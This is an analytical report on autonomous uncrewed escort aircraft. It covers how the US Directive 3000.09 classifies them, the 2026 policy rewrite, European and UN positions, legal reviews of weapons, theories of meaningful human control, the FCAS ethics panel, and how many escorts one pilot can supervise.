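### Four escorts under the directive's wording

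| What the escort does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at an aircraft that the pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | Not needed if it has no autonomous mode |
| Attacks any enemy aircraft it finds in an area that the pilot told it to clear | Autonomous | Needed before development and before fielding |
| Shoots down missiles heading for the formation while an operator supervises | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed |
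| Finds targets for other aircraft and carries no weapon | Outside the directive | Not needed |

The directive allows the escort's software to find and suggest a target, as long as the operator, here the pilot, selects it. The Ghost Bat's missile shot at Woomera would count as semi-autonomous under this wording, because an operator in the radar plane authorised an attack on one identified target. The pilot may also select a group, such as a particular flight of four bombers. If a fifth aircraft joins them after the order, the pilot has not selected it, so the escort must either distinguish it from the others or get a decision from the pilot.

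An order to clear an area would make the escort an autonomous weapon because it names no particular aircraft. Restricting the escort to one model of enemy fighter would not change this, because the directive does not count a general class or type as a specific target group. An abort button would make the escort operator-supervised, but it would still be autonomous. If the pilot instead used a radar picture to pick out the six aircraft then in the area and ordered the escort to attack those six, the weapon would be semi-autonomous. The two orders might lead to the same shots, but if an airliner strayed into the area a minute later, only the order to clear the area would leave the software to decide whether to attack it.

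The same escort might be able to carry out both orders. The directive requires a review for weapons that have both kinds of mode, but the exemption depends on how officials intend a weapon to function. If the software could clear an area but the Air Force did not intend to use that ability, the escort seems to be exempt under this wording. Commanders would then need approval before using the escort to clear an area. A software update could also add the ability long after the first escorts entered service.

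For crewed platforms, the 2012 directive exempted only "onboard" defence, which hardly describes one aircraft protecting another. The current version, from 2023, adds networked defence, which easily covers an escort that shoots down a missile aimed at a piloted fighter. An escort that attacks an enemy fighter 80 kilometres away, before that fighter has fired, is harder to describe as local defence against a time-critical attack. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles doesn't require the defence to be local or the attack to be time-critical, so on paper an escort has more freedom to defend itself or another escort than to defend a pilot.

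The 2012 directive's exemption for defensive weapons explicitly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The newer wording instead limits targets to materiel, a word the Pentagon uses for military equipment in general. That would normally include an aircraft, even with a crew inside, so a reader could argue that it permits an attack on a crewed fighter because the target is the machine.

Supervision requires an operator who can notice a mistaken response and stop it in time. A missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds, which leaves little time to do so. If jamming cuts the datalink, the operator cannot intervene at all. An escort that kept defending the formation after losing its link would no longer be supervised in any useful sense, so its designers could not rely on this exemption for that behaviour.

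Some escorts will carry jammers instead of missiles. The directive covers non-kinetic force as well as bombs and bullets, so a jammer that counts as a weapon and chooses which radars to disrupt could be an autonomous weapon system. It would normally need no senior review because it would use non-lethal force against equipment. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to an escort's ability to disable the same radar with malicious code, even though the effect on the enemy might be identical.

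### Is target-finding software part of the weapon?

Leaving out unarmed aircraft makes sense for a drone that photographs a coastline, but less sense for one whose software identifies a target that another aircraft fires on within seconds. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, have argued that target-finding software is part of the weapon.

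The Pentagon's definition of "weapon system" gives this argument some support. The directive refers to the Pentagon's military dictionary for the term, and the dictionary includes a weapon's related equipment along with the weapon. A scout that supplies the target could reasonably count as related equipment.

Suppose an unarmed scout selects a target and sends it to an armed escort, which fires automatically. Neither aircraft alone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system, because each does only one of the two required tasks, selecting and engaging targets. The escort isn't semi-autonomous either, because no operator chose the target. Together, however, the two aircraft select and engage the target without an operator. The classification therefore depends on which parts of a combined air system officials count as one weapon, and they could group those parts in many ways.

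A very wide boundary would also cause problems. It would include the navigation satellites that help guide almost every modern weapon, and reviewing each of their software updates as a change to a weapon would achieve little. A more workable rule would include any software whose output determines which object gets hit. That rule would count the scout's image-recognition network as part of the weapon but exclude the satellite's clock.

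Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap, and favours updating the definitions. The case for an update is fairly strong. Asking who selects the target shows clearly whether most escorts count as autonomous weapons, and weapons programmes have used this test since 2012. The test is harder to apply when several machines share the selection, or when an operator approves a long list of suggestions too quickly to examine them. A revised directive could address both cases and keep its basic categories.

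### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memo on AI that called for contracts letting the department use a supplier's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

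In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon's public directives website still has the January 2023 version. The senior review and its exemptions remain the policy until a replacement takes effect.

"Any lawful use" is a looser standard than the directive. The law of war does not require three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon, or engineers to show that they can reprogram it quickly. Those requirements are Pentagon policy, which the department can change without a vote in Congress. Section 1061 applies to any successor directive, so Congress would still receive notice of waivers. But if the new version abolished the review, there would be no waivers to report.

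The Pentagon has meanwhile continued fielding weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued guidance in November meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons would probably qualify for the directive's defensive exemptions. Hegseth had also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Exactly two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon could be setting up the command before its staff know which version of the directive will apply to their weapons.

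### Britain, France and Germany

Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt one in 2023, but it declined. The government's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy also accepts that real-time supervision may sometimes restrict a weapon unnecessarily. An uncrewed escort told to clear an area might therefore be acceptable if people had set its limits carefully enough.

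France defines fully autonomous weapons narrowly. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that can change its own rules for attacking targets and act without any assessment by commanders. France rejects such weapons but accepts lethal weapons with some autonomy if commanders keep control of the task and its limits in space and time. The escort clearing an area would probably be permitted, because it would follow rules that people had given it.

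German coalition agreements in 2018 and 2021 rejected lethal weapons outside human control and called for an international ban on them. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed that countries outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

These positions sound stricter than the American one, but they may restrict fewer aircraft. US policy counts both the escort that clears an area and the one that defends the formation as autonomous weapons, and allows both under conditions. The French definition would probably include neither, so France gives up little by rejecting every weapon that meets it. Differences in definition could matter for FCAS, since France and Germany would have to agree on what a shared escort's software may do. They could both oppose "fully autonomous"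 weapons and still disagree about an order to clear an area.

### The UN conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed a common rule on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to a UN transcript, the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work.

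The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules for these weapons. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Support may be weaker than this, since JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count of 98 states by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots that includes some that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

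Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous technologies, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments did not write that law with automated targeting in mind. Both sides have a point. An escort that cannot tell an airliner from a bomber would already be unlawful to use where both are flying. But the law does not specify how reliably an escort must tell them apart, or whether a person must look at each target.

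The agreement grew weaker during the last night. Løvold (2026) describes the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome. Supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

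The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had asked for a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, expressed regret. The convention is unlikely to produce a new rule on escorts before the end of 2028, and any member could still block one then.

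Farge notes that some observers want states to consider a separate process outside the convention. Governments avoided the veto this way for landmines and adopted a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. All three have large programmes for uncrewed combat aircraft, so a treaty without them would leave many of the world's escorts unregulated.

### When an update or a new partner makes a new weapon

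Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, France, Germany and Australia have ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the armed services buy or modify any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. An escort can therefore need a legal review even if it is exempt from the senior review.

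Each state carries out its own legal reviews of weapons and does not have to publish them. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can aim it at a lawful target. They can answer these questions for a rifle mostly from its design, but for an escort that identifies aircraft with a neural network, they depend on reliable tests of how often it is wrong in different weather and against different kinds of deception.

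It is hard to say when a weapon is "new" if its software changes every month. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews of new weapons includes existing weapons that a state has modified in a way that alters their function. Directive 3000.09 is more detailed. It requires another senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

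It is easy to tell whether some changes need a new legal review. Correcting an escort's centre of gravity, as General Atomics did after the YFQ-42A crash, affects airworthiness but not the choice of target. An update that lets an air-to-air escort attack lorries gives it new targets and new ways to harm civilians, so the update should have a new review.

Retraining the network that identifies aircraft is harder to classify. The specified missions and targets stay the same, but the escort may start to confuse different aircraft. Fully reviewing every monthly version would mean twelve reviews a year. Lawyers could instead approve a range of updates in advance, with a maximum rate of mistaken identifications and a fixed set of tests, and conduct another review only when an update falls outside that range. Engineers should compare each update with the version the lawyers reviewed, not just with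 last month's, because small changes could add up to a very different weapon without anyone noticing.

A new partner can change an escort's behaviour without changing its software. Suppose an escort that has always received its targets from an American radar plane starts taking them from an allied one with a less accurate radar. The escort is now more likely to hit an airliner, even though the aircraft and missile are the same. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this by requiring officials to confirm, before an autonomous weapon enters service, that a system is in place to detect changes in its "data inputs" and use. That check is part of the senior review, so it does not apply to a semi-autonomous escort, which may depend just as heavily on the radar plane.

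Article 36 could also apply, because it covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and a new way of combining aircraft might count as a new method. But a government could reasonably reply that aircraft have passed targets to each other for decades. In a coalition, the United States would review the escort, while the ally might see its radar plane as an unarmed aircraft that needs no weapons review. Unless the two governments agreed to examine the combination, both could complete their own checks without considering whether the escort could lawfully attack using the radar plane's data.

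## Meaningful human control over weapons

Classifying an escort by who selects its targets does not establish whether that person controls the attack. An escort would meet the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon even if a pilot approved every shot after looking at a screen for half a second, with no idea what the target was. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, under which people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force. Governments, campaigners and engineers all use the phrase but disagree about what it requires.

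### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In 2013 the British government said that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this commitment meant little unless the government explained what that control involved, and called for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

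In a 2016 briefing for UN delegates, Richard Moyes of Article 36 and the political scientist Heather Roff began with two arrangements that few people defend: a machine applying force with no human control, and a person pressing a fire button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude the second arrangement. Roff and Moyes asked for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the weapon and where it will be used, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable for the result.

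The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which differs from meaningful human control. A commander can exercise judgement and then have no further influence on the weapon, whereas control suggests that somebody can still direct or stop it. The word "appropriate" also allows for very little judgement if circumstances seem to justify it. US delegates told the UN talks in 2018 that no single level suits every weapon, and that automation can sometimes carry out a commander's intentions more faithfully than manual control.

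An order to clear an area of enemy fighters for two hours might well satisfy the American test if the commander had studied the area carefully. Article 36 would probably object that one decision covered several attacks that nobody had considered individually.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people control an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way of deciding responds to reasons, so that a good enough reason would have led them to act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account to systems of people and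 machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to check is to ask whether the system would act differently if the facts were different. An escort that fires at a bomber fails the condition if it would also have fired had the aircraft been an airliner, even if it has hit only bombers so far.

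Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for what it does.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, so an automatic gun that reliably fires only at incoming missiles could meet both. Approval is also not enough to meet them. If an operator approves a shot at an airliner because the screen labels it a bomber, a person has chosen the target, but the system has failed to track that person's reason, which was to hit bombers.

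The theory is hard to apply. A pilot may want above all to survive, while the commander wants the bomber destroyed and the law requires care for civilians, so somebody has to decide which of these reasons the escort should follow when they conflict. Tracking is also a matter of degree, since a neural network may respond correctly to 99 airliners and wrongly to the hundredth. Tracing is difficult in a combined air system because the relevant knowledge may be split between an engineer who knows that the network performs badly in cloud and a pilot who understands the battle. At least one of them has to understand enough about both the network and the battle, so meeting the condition depends partly on better training.

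### The case against force without human control

The argument that such force is wrong combines a claim about law with a claim about dignity:

1. An attack is lawful only if somebody judges the target, the danger to civilians and the military advantage in the circumstances of that attack.
2. Software cannot make these judgements, because they depend on context that nobody can fully describe in advance.
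3. Killing people without a human decision about them offends their dignity, even if they are lawful targets.
4. Without meaningful human control, software makes the judgements and no human being decides.

If all four premises are true, force without such control is unlawful and wrongs the people it kills. Critics have disputed every premise.

The law does not specify how close to impact the human judgement must come. People who launch a cruise missile may decide to attack hours before it arrives. But the rule of precaution obliges them to call off the attack if the facts change, which is difficult if nobody is watching. The law therefore seems to require human judgement about each attack, though not necessarily in the last few seconds.

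The American roboticist Ronald Arkin disputes the claim about software. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers. A robot has no fear or anger, and it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed because it does not need to protect itself. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He also pointed out that people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's computers had recorded it climbing.

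Arkin's claim is about what machines could do, and he supported a moratorium until they could do it. Air combat may be one of the easier places to start, because the sky contains fewer objects than a city street and many of them broadcast their identity. Proportionality would remain difficult to judge even there. His comparison also omits the option of combining a pilot with software. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks an attack if it would break a rule, and such software could equally restrain a human pilot. If the pilot and the software each had a veto, an air force could gain much of the benefit without removing the pilot, though one of them would wrongly block some lawful shots.

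The dignity premise does not depend on how well the software performs. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and should not hold power over human life. On this view, an algorithm treats the person it targets as a set of measurements, and nobody weighs whether that person should die. According to FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020), Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic bishop for the German armed forces, also warned the group that the human decision-maker could easily disappear behind an autonomous system, and that killing is never legitimate, least of all when nobody can take responsibility for it.

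The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has objected that people killed by conventional bombs lose no less dignity than those killed by autonomous weapons. A pilot who fires at a radar contact 60 kilometres away knows nothing about the person in the other cockpit, and an artillery crew does not consider each person in the trench it shells. If dignity required individual consideration, most long-range warfare would violate it. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that somebody at least made the decision and has to live with it. That claim is narrower, and a commander on the ground could be the one who decides.

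The dignity argument also applies only when the target includes people. It gives no reason to stop an escort from shooting down a missile or an enemy drone. As air forces put fewer people in aircraft, the argument will apply to fewer airborne targets, though it will still apply to everyone on the ground.

### What a jammed escort may do

Many officers and engineers accept much of this argument but reject its conclusion, because an enemy with only a jammer could disarm an escort that has to hold fire whenever its link fails. The piloted aircraft that relied on the escort might then be shot down. Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, told the FCAS working group that people often have no time to react to fast-moving threats. Fraunhofer VVS's *Responsible use of new technologies in the "Future Combat Air System" (FCAS)* concludes that automated decisions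 may be necessary and justified if people have set the rules and can judge whether those rules fit the situation.

This is a good argument for letting an escort intercept a missile when its link is down, but a much weaker one for letting it search for crewed aircraft to attack. The jamming that cuts the control link may also cut off reports of where friendly aircraft are, so the escort would be allowed to fire when it was less able to recognise them. Military need alone cannot make an attack lawful. A commander who expects jamming can plan for it, for example by approving particular targets in advance or keeping the escort close enough for a short-range link.

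### Control before the pilot takes off

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher on military targeting, objects that the debate focuses too much on one operator in the last moments before a weapon is released. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that armed forces already spread control across an organisation. NATO's targeting process begins with a commander's objectives. Staff then study possible targets, and specialists choose weapons and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves the targets and assigns forces to them, crews plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the results.

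A pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud on coordinates from headquarters. The pilot cannot see the building and may know little about why it is a target. Judged alone, this pilot falls well short of what Roff and Moyes asked for, but the organisation may have spent weeks checking the target and chosen a small warhead to protect the house next door. If a machine flew the same mission, most of that control would remain. Ekelhof's account therefore undermines the premise that no human decides on an attack if nobody is present when it happens.

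Control through planning fits air-to-air combat less well because analysts do not have time to study enemy fighters. Planners can set the area and the rules, but somebody or something has to identify each aircraft during the engagement. Spreading control among several people can also leave gaps, because each may assume that somebody else has made the important check. Pilots already drop bombs on targets they cannot assess, but that does not show that the practice is acceptable. An air force that relies on planning for control has to show that the planners' information will still be correct when the weapon arrives.

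### Three hard cases

In the first case, a pilot approves an attack on a bomber, and the link to the escort fails five seconds later. The escort needs another minute to reach a firing position. A person chose this target, so the attack passes a test based on who pressed the button. Tracking depends on what the escort can do in that minute, during which a bomber flying at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres. If the escort's own radar follows the bomber continuously, the target is still the aircraft the pilot approved. But if the escort loses the bomber for 20 seconds and then finds an aircraft nearby, it would be choosing its own target by attacking that aircraft.

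The pilot might also have learned during the minute that the bomber was friendly, and would have had no way to cancel the order. Crews accept a similar risk when they fire a long-range missile, which may fly for about as long, but they would be unlikely to accept it for an hour. A sensible design would therefore make an approval lapse after a short, fixed time or as soon as the escort lost track of the target. Tracing would require the pilot to know about that limit before giving the order. The 2012 version of the US directive was looser. It barred a semi-autonomous uncrewed aircraft that had lost its link from attacking targets that an operator had not already selected, but it set no time limit for attacking targets that an operator had selected.

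In the second case, a pilot orders an escort to defend the formation. When a missile approaches, the pilot's reason for the order is obvious, nobody is on board the target, and waiting for permission could be fatal. The order itself can be enough control here, provided the escort reliably recognises missiles. An enemy fighter is a harder case because, if it turns away, it generally remains a lawful target, but shooting it down may no longer serve the purpose of the order. An escort that chased it for 80 kilometres would not have broken the law, but it would have stopped tracking the pilot's reason.

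Defensive automation has also killed friendly aircrew. FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) records that members of the FCAS working group cited Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, as having used highly automated functions for 30 years without raising significant questions. In March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an enemy anti-radar missile. The battery's crew had very little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The crew controlled the launch, but the system had failed to distinguish a friendly aircraft from an enemy missile.

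In the third case, a commander approves attacks on any military aircraft in an area, and an airliner strays into it ten minutes later. Nobody has made a decision about the airliner. If the commander understood the escort's limits and accepted responsibility, tracing would be satisfied. But if the escort cannot tell an airliner from a bomber, tracking fails, and the commander's acceptance of responsibility does not protect the passengers. Planners can reduce the risk by checking civil flight plans, closing the airspace and keeping the approval short, as Ekelhof's account would suggest. Such planning misses events like a stray airliner, so the escort would need a reliable way to recognise one or a person who could still stop the attack.

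Asking a pilot to approve the shot would help only if the pilot had better information than the escort. How carefully the pilot can check depends on how many aircraft need attention at once.

### A panel on ethics for FCAS

The working group that heard Koch and Overbeck tried to turn principles like these into engineering requirements. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, both working on FCAS, founded it in September 2019. At its public launch in May 2020, Fraunhofer FKIE called it an independent panel that would "define and propose" ethical and legal guard rails, with unpaid members bound only by their conscience. Its organisers, Keisinger and Koch, asked how to guarantee that the system would be "under the full control of a responsible human operator at all times".

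FCAS Forum's *Experts panel* profiles 17 members. Three worked for Airbus: the head of its FCAS programme, the chief architect, and Florian Keisinger, a historian who ran the company's FCAS campaign. The others came mostly from German ministries, universities, think tanks and foundations, and included two theologians, a novelist and several arms control researchers. The founders wanted to bring in the partner countries, but the attendance lists in FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* include one Spanish officer and no French officials, so the panel could hardly set rules for an aircraft that France would also design and fly.

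The group's most detailed early document came from Airbus staff. Azzano, Boria and colleagues, in *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, identified eight uses of AI:

- planning missions and changing the plan in flight
- detecting and identifying targets
- building a shared picture of the situation
- guiding and controlling groups of aircraft
- assessing threats and aiming weapons
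- detecting cyber attacks
- training operators
- reducing the cost of production and maintenance

They considered the last three to be of relatively little ethical concern. For target identification, they tried a checklist of 131 questions that an EU expert group had written for AI in general. They used only the parts on transparency and accountability, and found that about 90% of those questions applied.

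This result shows that the questions were relevant, but not what the answers should be. The engineers also left for future work the part on human agency and oversight, which bears most directly on human control. They listed weapon release, loss of the datalink and unplanned targets among the situations for which meaningful human control still needed a definition. The three cases above involve much the same situations.

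FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) records one objection from April 2021 that the checklist applied just as well to Facebook, and that nobody could derive "ethics by design" from it. Panel members proposed studying particular uses in detail, with pilots involved, and giving engineers the resulting requirements as standards.

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

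The panel's most concrete product was a computer simulation. Airbus hired Fraunhofer FKIE and a small company, DMI, to develop it, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's announcement, *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch et al., 2023) describes the finished version. In it, an uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force and looks for enemy air-defence vehicles among civilian infrastructure. Airbus's recognition software marks possible targets in an artificial video, and the user confirms each one, rejects it or marks it for further investigation.

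To help the user decide, the simulation shows a heatmap of the parts of the image that led the software to its classification. A method called LIME produces the heatmap by altering parts of the image many times, recording how the classification changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. LIME does not need access to the internal workings of the recognition software, which Airbus supplied as a black box.

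A heatmap can expose some mistakes, such as software classifying a truck by the road beneath it, but it cannot show that a classification is correct. One early version of the scenario concerned the SA-22, a Russian air-defence system carried on a heavy four-axle truck, and the scenario's designers warned that software might confuse it with a construction vehicle. A heatmap might highlight the wheels and long body on either vehicle.

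Panel members also struggled with the percentages that the software displayed. FCAS Forum (2021) reports a warning that some people would find 80% high and others low, and that rules of engagement never name a percentage at which an operator may confirm a target. A percentage can also mislead. If an area contains 10 launchers and 190 other heavy trucks, and the software flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of the other trucks, it will flag 9 launchers and between 9 and 10 other trucks, so slightly more than half of its alarms will be false. An operator told only that the software was right about 95% of the time could easily approve too many.

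Pilots also have little time to decide. At the April 2021 meeting, members called it very unrealistic to give a pilot 30 seconds for such a decision, because the usual window is about 3 to 5 seconds. A pilot could hardly study a heatmap in that time. The German Air Force also confirmed that recognising the target in this scenario would be hopeless without AI. If so, the user cannot check the software by looking at the video alone, and pressing "confirm" may be little more than a formality. Members suggested adding other evidence, such as intercepted radar signals, and designing the system to give operators more time.

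One member asked in October 2021 what the ethical challenge in the scenario was. Osswald and colleagues answer only in part. They present the simulation as a basis for discussion and mention that it collects users' reactions, but report no results from users. An experiment could have tested whether the explanations improved people's control by comparing how many false targets they approved with and without the heatmap, and with 5 seconds or 30.

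### A contractor's panel and its critics

Critics of company ethics panels often call them ethics washing, meaning that a firm talks about ethics to look responsible and avoid firmer rules. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase in 2019 about the EU expert group behind the 131 questions. He had been a member, and complained that the group had dropped its "red lines", including one against lethal autonomous weapons, under pressure from industry-friendly members. His criticism was not about FCAS, but Airbus had an even more direct interest in what a panel concluded about its own product. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna who advised the panel, told it in 2020 that companies were desperately looking for principles they could sell to the press.

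The panel's openness counts in its favour. It published minutes in which members criticised Airbus's work, and it invited people who had argued for stricter limits on autonomous weapons. But it had no power to stop or change anything, Airbus employees sat on it, and Airbus commissioned its main product. The minutes from 2021 to 2023 record no requirement that the FCAS designers adopted or dropped on its advice.

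The founders' position also shifted. A Heinrich Böll Foundation essay that closely follows Koch's *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (2022) calls it "misleading" to require that a person can intervene immediately at all times. It argues that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may be justifiable, and sometimes necessary. This could be consistent with tracking and tracing, but it differs greatly from Keisinger and Koch's original description of an operator in full control at all times.

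Janes (2020) reported that the panel would last as long as the FCAS programme. The latest meeting listed on its website was in March 2023. In June 2026 the French and German leaders agreed to scrap the joint fighter (Rinke, 2026). A German official quoted by AFP (2026) said that the network connecting aircraft and drones would continue as a European system. By November, Linnemann (2026) was describing FCAS as history and Germany's next fighter as still undecided.

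The panel had assumed that a new piloted aircraft would be at the centre of the system, with its crew making the decisions. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has questioned whether Germany needs to develop such an aircraft. If Germany does not develop one, its engineers will have to decide whether the person controlling an escort sits in an older fighter, a command aircraft or a ground station, and how much that person can know about the target from there.

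## How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

A person controlling escorts has limited attention, whether working from a fighter, a radar plane or a ground station. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that past proposals range from three to eight escorts per piloted fighter, and that it is unclear how many the US Air Force now expects one person to manage. The first time an F-22 pilot directed any of the new escorts, in October 2026, the pilot directed only one.

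### Attention, awareness and trust

Directing an escort is a form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and changes plans while the machine steers. A pilot who tells an escort to patrol an area is supervising it, whereas a Reaper crew flies its aircraft by hand. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that manual control takes much more attention, so one person can handle fewer aircraft that way.

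Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) define workload in *Reshaping Airpower* as the task load, mental effort or stress a person perceives. A radio call adds little to a pilot's workload on a quiet flight to the combat area but may be too much during a missile attack.

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. A pilot may see that an escort has turned south, understand that it is short of fuel, and predict that it will be gone before the next attack. A pilot who notices only the turn can do little with that information.

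Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests despite evidence against it. For example, a pilot might approve a shot at an aircraft the system has labelled a bomber, even though another screen shows an airliner's transponder signal at the same position. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that a system's interface can contribute to the bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

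A person's trust in a machine is calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. If an escort keeps formation well but often misidentifies aircraft in cloud, the supervising pilot should rely on it to keep formation but check its identifications in cloud. Too much trust encourages automation bias, while too little makes the pilot keep checking an escort that is working well.

### The fan-out calculation

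Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can run the fan-out. The measure comes from Brigham Young University in Utah, where Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed estimating it from two times. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back to its best. The formula is

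fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an escort can manage alone for 60 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one pilot can supervise 60/20 + 1, or four, escorts. While one escort flies alone, the pilot has time to deal with three others. If combat cuts the neglect time to 10 seconds, the result is 10/20 + 1, or one and a half, so the pilot can supervise one escort but not two. Crandall and colleagues expect neglect time to shrink as a robot's surroundings become more complicated, so a pilot may not be able to supervise as many escorts in combat as on patrol.

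The formula leaves out the pilot's other work. In the first example, each escort takes 20 seconds out of every 80, a quarter of the pilot's time, so four escorts take all of it. But a fighter pilot also has to fly a jet and watch for missiles. If that takes half the pilot's time, there is only enough left for two escorts. The table shows how long each escort would have to manage alone for the proposed ratios to work, still assuming that it then needs 20 seconds of attention:

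| Escorts per pilot | Neglect time needed if the pilot does nothing else | Neglect time needed if the pilot's own jet takes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 4 | 60 seconds | 140 seconds |
| 8 | 140 seconds | 300 seconds |

An escort on patrol might well manage alone for five minutes. That is much less likely in a missile fight, because a long-range missile may reach its target in about a minute. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance suffered significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, even though they still had time to spare. In the 60-second example, supervising three escorts would keep an operator busy 75% of the time, even one on the ground with no aircraft to fly.

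The formula also assumes that the pilot notices every problem at once and that no two escorts need help together. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the time an aircraft spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An average wait of 20 seconds would reduce the answer from four to two and a half.

Poorly calibrated trust reduces the number further. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can operate alone from how long the person thinks it can. A pilot who checks every 20 seconds on an escort that could manage for 60 can handle only two. A pilot who leaves the same escort for two minutes will find that it has been in trouble for one minute. In the study, the older formulas overestimated how many robots people could run, and in the paper's model this overestimate grows as people misjudge the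 robots more.

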